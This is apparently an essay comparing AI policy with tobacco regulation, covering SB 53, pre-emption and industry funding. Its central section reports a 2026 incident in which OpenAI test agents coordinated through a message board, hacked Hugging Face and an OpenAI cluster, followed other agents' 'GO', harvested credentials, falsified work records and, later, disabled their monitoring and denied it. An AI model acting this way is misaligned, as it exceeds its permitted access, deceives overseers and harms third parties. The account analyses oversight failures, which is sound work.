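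The nuclear example is weaker than it looks, because physicists could calculate the energy of a nuclear explosion from a well-tested theory. No comparable theory predicts what a more capable AI model will do. The energy industry example is closer, though climate models also rest on established physics. Decades ago, ExxonMobil researchers modelled future global warming fairly accurately while the company publicly stressed the uncertainty.

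Bommasani and his colleagues use tobacco mainly as a lesson about disclosure. In their account, the tobacco companies hid what they knew until lawsuits forced it out, and resisted stronger warnings, including a proposed South Dakota law that would have put a skull and crossbones on cigarette packs. They conclude that AI developers should publish their safety practices and that outsiders should check them. They add that they are not suggesting AI companies share the tobacco companies' motives.

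Secrecy explains less of the tobacco delay than this account implies. The decisive studies were public, and governments had accepted their conclusions years before the first American law. Disclosure would have mattered more in court. But secrecy may matter more for AI, because outside researchers can't examine an unreleased model unless its developer lets them, whereas Doll and Hill could study smokers without Imperial Tobacco's help.

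Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law took effect in January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes SB 1047 as the stricter version.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Required | Required |
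| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No limit on release |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Reporting a serious incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

SB 53 almost entirely regulates process. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm has to result from the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The strictest duties fall on developers with revenues above $500 million a year, which must publish a plan for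 managing such risks, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

The law also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. It protects employees from retaliation if they report a serious danger. Such protection could have helped Jeffrey Wigand when Brown and Williamson sued him. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties.

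SB 53 will produce less evidence than its supporters might hope. Companies must report a model's escape from their control only if it causes death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if the deception happens outside tests designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Many near misses would fall outside these definitions. The public will see only anonymised yearly summaries of the reports, starting in 2027.

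Nobody outside the companies has to check their claims either. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) records that an earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a campaign group's critique, predicts that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the new regime "foundational but limited". Both criticisms seem right, though California probably had to pass an AI disclosure law to learn what one leaves out.

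### State laws and federal pre-emption

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since passed laws on safety plans, transparency and incident reports. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

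Several federal politicians want to replace these state laws with a single national rule, or with none. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

The 2026 proposals offered more federal regulation in return. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a House draft that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's objection that the draft did too little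 about the dangers of advanced AI.

In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. It would require independent audits, which SB 53 does not, and set national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). By September, senators were drafting a stronger bill that would place a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

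Whether pre-emption would weaken protection depends on the federal rule that comes with it. In 1965 Congress required a weak cigarette warning and barred states from requiring stronger ones. A federal power to block dangerous models would be far stronger than anything in SB 53, so a state might lose little if it accepted pre-emption to get that power. A three-year bar on state laws in return for only disclosure would be worse, particularly if Congress extended the bar before anyone knew whether disclosure worked.

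The case for a single national rule is also stronger for advanced AI than it was for smoking. When one town banned smoking in restaurants, its neighbours could compare the results. A developer that writes a safety plan for California will probably use the same plan everywhere, so different state laws create few useful comparisons. California accepted part of this argument in SB 53, which pre-empts new rules on catastrophic risk by the state's cities and counties. But states can still act when Congress won't, and their laws give Congress a model.

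On 15 September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress was far from a consensus and that Trump still opposed regulation. By early December Congress had passed none of these proposals, and the state laws remained in force.

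## The agent break-in of July 2026 and the response

Before July 2026, people who warned of an AI catastrophe could cite laboratory tests, theories and minor mishaps. That month, AI agents (models that carry out long computer tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing the agents. The break-in was far from a catastrophe, but it was public and unusually well documented. It is therefore a good test of whether a visible incident can trigger AI policy, as expert reports and lawsuits triggered tobacco policy.

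### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In each of the test's 898 tasks, an agent had to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, to prove that it had got in. From 8 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks with fewer safeguards than the versions its customers use. It had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other.

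According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave messages for each other on a shared system for installing software and reach the internet through it. On 11 July hundreds of them began attacking Hugging Face. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. By 19 July agents had also taken control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. A security alert that day led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests.

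Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents four days later and disclosed its role on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. In early July the agents' activity crashed the shared system, and the security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages. The people handling the crash did not know about the message board, so OpenAI resumed testing. OpenAI has software that checks its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running it on these tests. It says the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

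### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, work at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack.

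Those 700 were more than half of the agents on the board but at most a few percent of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. The lower share is the better estimate of how often an agent in such a test will join an attack, because the higher share covers only agents that had already met others that were cheating.

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, more than to steal answers. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they expected the scoring software to read the records of their work and reject a flag they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the software never made that check, so the attack did nothing for their scores.

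This motive is reassuring in one way, since METR did not find agents trying to hurt people or seize power. But an agent that breaks into a company to pass a test is still dangerous. Some of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their instructions. One stopped for that reason, then carried on after another agent posted "GO" on the board. Others refused to take part. Some abandoned their own tasks to collect passwords and access that might be useful to the group. The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their work. METR found falsified entries, all minor, in about 7 percent of the records it evaluated.

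These findings warrant caution. OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine, could remove non-public information from their report, and limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges weighing the risk that its report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. The records were so long that the investigators had to use AI agents for much of the reading, and they described those agents as often unreliable. The counts of agents and messages are probably close to correct, but the account of motive depends more on judgement.

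A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation under such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted a law giving investigators the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has. METR has also called for independent investigations that trace misbehaviour to its cause and test whether a company's fixes would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

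### Was it a warning shot?

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", meaning evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. *What happened*, a newsletter article, uses the term "clean warning shots" for events with AI unambiguously at the centre, and urges policymakers to treat this as one. One of the three investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident might be the last major warning shot we get.

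Some security specialists saw a more ordinary failure. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the lasting lessons are old ones, such as isolating any system that runs untrusted code and guarding passwords, and that only the attacker's speed and autonomy were new. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, from the security company Recorded Future, accepts that the incident should alarm people, but for different reasons than OpenAI gave.

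OpenAI's own evidence supports the critics. When it later gave a model the instructions and software that ChatGPT users get, the model was more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test. Better management could therefore have prevented the break-in. But developers sometimes have to test models without the usual safeguards to learn what the models can do, so the danger will return with each stronger model unless the isolation works.

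Calling the event a warning shot may also have suited OpenAI. OpenAI added that other companies' models would soon have similar abilities, which draws attention to the technology and away from the monitoring it had not switched on. This does not make the warning false, and a cigarette company in the 1950s would hardly have published such an unflattering account of its own product.

By September Anthropic had also reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not learn of it until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, November 2026). By 16 October OpenAI had published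 19 cases, most of them from May or June (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*, October 2026).

OpenAI was searching old records for misbehaviour it had missed, so the growing list does not show that agents were behaving worse in October than in May. Two cases that OpenAI described on 20 October are more worrying because they were recent. Agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the software that monitored them, and one then falsely denied it. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

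### Five months of responses

| Date in 2026 | Step | Can anyone enforce it? | Link to the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August | OpenAI announces new safeguards | No | OpenAI states it |
| 14 September | President Trump calls fears of AI a hoax | – | Timing only |
| 29 September | White House Accord | No | One clause on hacking, and timing |
| 4 October | Federal task force | – | Timing only |
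| 12 November | Advocacy groups file a suit over loss of control | A court could | Same kind of danger |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | A court could | The complaint cites the attack |
| 30 November | Anthropic delays training a model | No | Anthropic denies one |
| 3 December | Deadlines for auditors | No | Through the Accord |

Eight weeks after the break-in became public, Trump wrote that he was the "Hoax Buster" and that AI taking over and destroying the world was another hoax. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reports that he compared such fears to warnings about climate change. He also called himself a sufficient guardrail and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). His posts did not contradict the evidence from July, since someone could believe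 all of METR's report and still doubt that AI will destroy the world. But they show that a well-documented incident need not change a president's view of the larger danger.

Fifteen days later, Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

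The companies made their first joint commitment 80 days after the attack on Hugging Face began. The first US cigarette law came about 15 years after the 1950 studies, but a voluntary promise is more comparable to the tobacco companies' "Frank Statement", which came less than four years after those studies.

### What links the break-in to the Accord

The best evidence is in the Accord's text, which calls on companies to make sure their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. That clause would be odd if nothing had happened, and Mascellino connects it with the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The Accord also covers models during training. The model that did most of the damage in July was for internal use only, so a check just before release would not have covered it.

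The other evidence is a journalist's interpretation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) presents the Accord as Washington's response to the worst run of AI safety failures so far. Trump and his adviser David Sacks, both quoted in the article, explain it differently. Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", and Sacks credited Trump's leadership.

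The government was also moving in this direction before July. On 2 June Trump signed an order creating a voluntary review of advanced models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented the order mainly as a way to strengthen the country's cyber defences. On the day of the Accord, the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). The break-in probably influenced what the companies promised, but there is little sign that it changed the government's preference for promises over rules.

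Anthropic's delay is the clearest case where timing could be mistaken for evidence that the break-in caused a response. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). He said no incident had prompted this. The events of the summer may have influenced him anyway, but the timing alone doesn't show that they did. The delay's effect may also be small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

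OpenAI's own pause is much more firmly linked to the incident. Afterward, the company delayed some training, moved staff to security and alignment, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

### What the Accord requires, and of whom

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it, and Amodei called it only "a start". It has one page of text and one of signatures. It calls for four layers of control: monitoring by the company, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members to oversee the rest. It also mentions that laws may eventually make sense.

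The companies will play a large part in filling in the details, because they agreed to meet regularly to set AI safety standards. On 3 December the White House set deadlines. The companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The deadlines make it easier to see which companies have broken their promises, but there is still no penalty for doing so. One of Britain's voluntary agreements with cigarette companies failed because the companies were competing with each other, and AI companies compete at least as hard.

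Secrecy also makes the government's role hard to judge. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups, asks the administration to publish its framework for reviewing advanced models so that Congress can use it when writing laws.

Whether the Accord deals with the causes of the break-in depends on which cause one has in mind.

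| Cause, according to OpenAI | OpenAI's remedy | Nearest provision in the Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewarded some forms of cheating | Reward agents for reporting broken tasks or stopping | Monitor alignment |
| Agents followed instructions from other agents | Train them to distrust unauthorised instructions | Monitor alignment |
| Monitoring did not cover the tests | Require it for tests of powerful models that use tools | Internal team checks the monitoring |
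| Staff did not act on signs in late May | Clear rules on who responds and who can stop a test | Board committee hears of problems |

The Accord best addresses the last two rows, which are management failures. An auditor in June could have asked why the monitoring software was not running on the most dangerous tests. The Accord does less about the first two rows, because monitoring can detect that a model has learned to cheat but cannot by itself teach it not to. Teaching it not to cheat is a research problem, and OpenAI's October cases suggest that the company had not solved it.

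This is a reasonable division of labour, since no government could write a rule today that would stop models from cheating. But one obvious gap is that the Accord does not require companies to tell the public when an agent escapes. California's SB 53 requires a report of an escape only if someone dies or is injured.

### The suits over loss of control

California's suit of 16 November is closer to what worked against tobacco. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). Unlike the consumer suits over ChatGPT, it doesn't depend on whether a chatbot made anyone ill. Nobody disputes that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so much of the argument will be about what OpenAI should have expected and done.

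Much of the evidence about what OpenAI knew is already public. The company has admitted that a team saw warning signs in May. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day the companies signed the Accord that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. In the tobacco cases, it took a leak and decades of litigation to show what executives knew. OpenAI could still answer that the agents used previously unknown security flaws and that it published its mistakes voluntarily. If a court punishes it heavily for facts it disclosed itself, other companies may disclose less.

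A lawsuit also needs a harm to remedy. The states that sued the tobacco companies had decades of medical bills, while the July attack did limited damage to one company. A victory for California might therefore matter more for establishing what counts as careless testing than for the money OpenAI would have to pay.

### Do incidents speed up policy?

British history suggests that a visible incident can prompt policy faster than gradual harm does. Parliament passed the Clean Air Act four years after the London smog of 1952, but British cigarette packets carried no warning until 1971, although smoking killed far more people. The smog was a single event that everyone in the city could see, so ministers could not wait for people to forget it, whereas lung cancer deaths came one at a time and looked like ordinary misfortune.

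The July break-in was a single event too, but it killed no one, and few people outside the industry would have noticed it without news coverage. It also had no ready remedy. Londoners knew what smoke was and where it came from, whereas specialists still disagree about whether the break-in was mainly a problem of AI or of poor security.

Repeated incidents can also make people less worried. When companies disclose the nineteenth case, it sounds less shocking than the first, especially if the earlier ones did little damage. Engineers became used to damaged seals on the space shuttle in the same way before Challenger broke apart. People can also explain each case separately, by blaming a broken task, a missing monitor or a careless team. Each explanation may be correct, but together they can hide the fact that agents keep doing things nobody asked them to do.

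To know whether the break-in changed public opinion, a pollster would have to ask the same question before and after July, as Gallup did around the Surgeon General's 1964 report. A poll taken only afterwards could not separate the effect of the break-in from existing concern.

An incident is also not necessary for a binding law, since California passed SB 53, which binds AI companies, without one. By early December 2026, the break-in had led to a faster response than any tobacco study did, but a weaker one than SB 53.

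## Money, doubt and alarm in the AI debate

Cigarette companies paid to maintain doubt about the harms of smoking after the evidence had become strong. AI companies also pay for research and lobby governments, but some of their leaders warn the public that their own products could be catastrophic. Company money could therefore distort the AI debate by encouraging either doubt or alarm.

### Who pays AI researchers

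In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) compared technology companies' funding of academics with tobacco companies' funding. They looked up all 267 tenure-track research professors of computer science at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley and counted how many had ever received money from any of 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The table leaves out professors whose records were too thin to judge.

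| Professors | Had a company grant or award | Had any financial tie, including past jobs and student funding |
|---|---|---|
| All computer scientists | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Those working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| Those with a paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The 97 percent figure is weaker than it sounds. It omits 16 professors with a paper on AI ethics because Abdalla and Abdalla could not determine whether they had ties. If none of them did, the figure would be 65 percent. The omissions may also bias the figure upwards, because a professor who lists a Google award on a web page counts as a "yes", while one with a nearly empty page counts as unknown. The definition of a tie is also broad enough to include an internship, such as the one Mohamed Abdalla had at Google.

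Professors who wrote about ethics were no more likely to have a company grant than other AI professors. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that companies singled out potential critics for funding.

Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that four elite universities cannot represent all of academia, and they do not accuse the technology companies of trying to manipulate anyone. They point out that we know the tobacco companies' intentions only because of lawsuits, and that no court has forced the release of similar documents on AI. They call the comparison with tobacco polarising and imperfect, but chose it partly because people's dislike of tobacco money might make them think harder about conflicts of interest. The same dislike might also lead readers to conclude too much from the paper's figures, which show only that companies had the opportunity to influence research.

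The share with company funding is lower when counting papers instead of people. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. The two results are compatible, since a professor who once won a Google award may write most papers with other money. Between 2018 and 2022, 12 percent of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funding and 2 percent of papers with none. This may be because companies choose the strongest researchers.

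The 9 percent is a minimum, because it counts only what researchers acknowledged, and it dates from the year ChatGPT appeared. Research on social media suggests how much acknowledgements can leave out. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, checked 295 papers in leading journals against public records of grants, jobs and joint work with four technology companies. While 20 percent of the papers revealed a tie, the records showed that 49 percent had one recent enough to require disclosure under the journals' rules. The records were also incomplete, capturing only 14 percent of the years in which journal editors' CVs showed company funding.

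Company ties were also unusually common in research on why users share misinformation and scarce in research on the platforms' own dynamics. Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not show that money caused this difference, but *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) explains how it could without any dishonesty. A company funds scientists whose subjects happen to suit it, and those scientists publish more, win promotion and go on to judge other people's work.

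The tobacco industry's research committee avoided the question of whether cigarettes were dangerous. The pattern may be different in AI, where companies study some of the most alarming dangers of their products but may neglect the more ordinary ones. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), corporate research concentrates on work done before release, such as alignment and testing, and pays less attention to problems that arise in use, such as bias.

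### Lobbying and public comments

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, searched news articles for signs of companies influencing AI regulation. The team, from Trinity College Dublin, Edinburgh, Delft and Carnegie Mellon, listed 27 mechanisms of "capture", the process by which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. These include lobbying, bribery, sponsoring conferences and exaggerating what AI can do. Two researchers read each of 100 articles and marked any mechanisms they found. The team had collected 25 of the articles through its own reading, and the other 75 were Reuters reports published around three international AI summits and the negotiations on the European Union's AI Act.

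They found 249 instances. The most common kinds were trying to shape public debate and breaking or stretching laws on matters such as copyright and privacy. The most frequent accompanying arguments were that regulation stifles innovation (16 percent of articles) and that it is red tape (15 percent).

These counts depend heavily on who chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles the team collected, but in only 3 percent of the Reuters reports. The judgements were also difficult. Before discussing their differences, the two readers had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and none in common in 35. Birhane and colleagues say that they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, so their conclusion that policymakers should treat it as an emergency goes well beyond their data.

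The University of Edinburgh's announcement *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* compares AI companies' techniques with those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. Part of the resemblance arises because the team based its list of techniques partly on research into those industries.

Cigarette companies spent decades disputing the facts, whereas AI companies and their allies, at least in this study's sample, mostly disputed whether regulation was worthwhile. Birhane and colleagues sorted the arguments in the articles into eleven types, and none is that the harm is unproven. Playing down risks is one of the 27 mechanisms, but the recurring arguments were about cost, national competition and freedom.

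A company that wants to dispute the facts can do so in public comments, which US agencies generally have to invite and consider before they make a rule. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used software to extract the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses submitted 709 of the comments, more than any other group.

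| Commenter | Sources cited, relative to a business comment of the same length |
|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 |
| Businesses | 1.0 (about four sources in a comment of typical length) |
| Individuals | 0.6 |

Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues found little sign that companies use comments alone to overwhelm regulators with technical information, one way an industry can capture them. They also argue that citing so little evidence conflicts with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy, and they describe those calls as a potential delay tactic.

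That charge would be stronger if the study had shown that the companies calling for evidence were the ones that cited little. The business category includes any company that commented, not only AI developers, and a count of citations doesn't measure whether the sources were good. Companies are also often represented by trade associations, which cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, and they can make their case in private meetings, where citations aren't counted.

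### Election money on both sides

AI money also went into the US midterm elections of November 2026, mostly through super PACs, which can raise unlimited sums for political advertising. They spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of that money came from two rival networks.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
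|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, with one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Prominent backers | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Spending on Alex Bores, a New York candidate | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

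*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a non-profit linked to Public First on condition that none of it be spent on elections. Leading the Future's filing with the election regulator, *FEC Form 3X* (2026), records $25 million in contributions in the first three months of the year.

The filings do not show everything. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises The Intercept's finding that the network sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

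Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, lost his primary even though his supporters outspent his opponents by nearly two to one. The winner had also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans backed by either network in close races also lost. But it was a good year for Democrats, so these defeats are weak evidence about what the money achieved.

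This spending differs from the funding of doubt because Leading the Future campaigns openly for the light regulation its backers want. The AI companies are also divided, whereas all but one of the major cigarette companies attended the 1953 meeting that led to their industry's joint campaign. In 2026, OpenAI's president and Anthropic's chief executive gave money to rival networks that backed opposite sides of the same race.

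### Why would a company warn about its own product?

Cigarette executives said in public that nobody had proved their product harmful, whereas the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that tobacco companies asked for more research into present harms, while AI companies direct attention to future ones.

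The executives may mean what they say. The best evidence is that they sometimes act on their warnings to their own disadvantage. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 after finding that the model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Employees seem worried too. A researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If the warnings were only a pose, we would expect the staff to be calm in private, but no leaked document seems to have shown that.

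But sincerity makes it harder to understand why they keep building. The researcher said they do so because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. That may be true, but every company in a race can give the same reason.

Others see the warnings as marketing. Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Tech Futures*, compares them to the computer industry's old sales technique of spreading "fear, uncertainty and doubt" about rivals' products. AI companies now spread fear about their own products, which implies that the products are powerful and that only their makers can be trusted with them. In February 2019 OpenAI declined to release the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because people might misuse it. It released the full version that November, and no disaster followed. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its abilities,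 but the company also described the model as very expensive to run, so it may have given up less by withholding the model than it appeared to.

Both companies also had investors to impress. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes them preparing to sell shares to the public while trying to assure governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks. A warning that helps with investors can still be true, and warnings can also hurt business. OpenAI planned to limit Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, which restricts what it can sell. A campaign-finance researcher quoted by Sledge blamed the industry's unpopularity partly on talk that AI will take people's jobs and perhaps kill them.

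A more political suspicion is that the companies want to write the rules. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, describes a cynical interpretation that leaders exaggerate the danger so that regulators will rely on them for guidance. Kayser-Bril adds that talk of extinction drew attention away from discrimination and deepfakes just as the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. He notes that Elon Musk and other executives called in March 2023 for a pause in training powerful models, and that none of them paused. Musk had already incorporated his own AI company, xAI, that month.

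The European example is less clear than Kayser-Bril suggests. He reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in September 2023, praised voluntary rules and later pushed to weaken the Act. But the final Act placed duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which the companies would be unlikely to choose.

The idea that companies use warnings as a weapon against rivals fits Anthropic better than OpenAI, since Anthropic gives money to a group that supports tighter rules. The strictest duties in California's SB 53 apply only to developers with large revenues, so the target might be large competitors rather than small ones. A safety scorecard described by Axios gave Anthropic and OpenAI good marks for sharing information and assessing risk, and found a wide gap between the leading three companies and others such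 as Meta and xAI. A law that required every company to do what Anthropic already does would cost Meta more than Anthropic. However, a company that sincerely feared its rivals' carelessness would support the same law.

### Philanthropy and alarm

Sceptics say charitable money buys alarm the way tobacco money bought doubt. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, has been one of the largest funders of work on catastrophic AI risk. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was also helping to pay for fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. If one donor supports the researchers, the campaigners and the advisers, a politician may hear the same worry from several people and mistake it for independent agreement.

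The usual reply is that cigarette companies profited from doubt, whereas a charity earns nothing when people fear AI. That difference is real, but it is only a partial answer. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. A researcher whose grant depends on a danger also has a reason not to conclude that the danger is small, even if the donor never asks for a particular result.

Philanthropists fund other views too. Birhane's laboratory, which studies corporate influence, has grants from the MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Group, among others. Abdalla and Abdalla recall that when a campaign group reported on Google's payments to academics, Google questioned the report because Oracle, a competitor, funded the group. If we dismissed every claim whose author had an interested funder, very little of the AI debate would be left. It would be more useful to know whether a funder has ever supported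 work that contradicted its own view and let people publish it.

### What insiders reveal

The public learned what Brown and Williamson knew about nicotine because a paralegal secretly copied its papers. AI companies disclose much more voluntarily. When they release a major new model, they usually publish a system card that describes the tests they ran and the failures they found. In August 2026 Anthropic issued a 186-page risk report that disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

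Outside bodies also sometimes examine AI models. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests. The models tried to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into a public software project. Most of the actions came from one Anthropic model.

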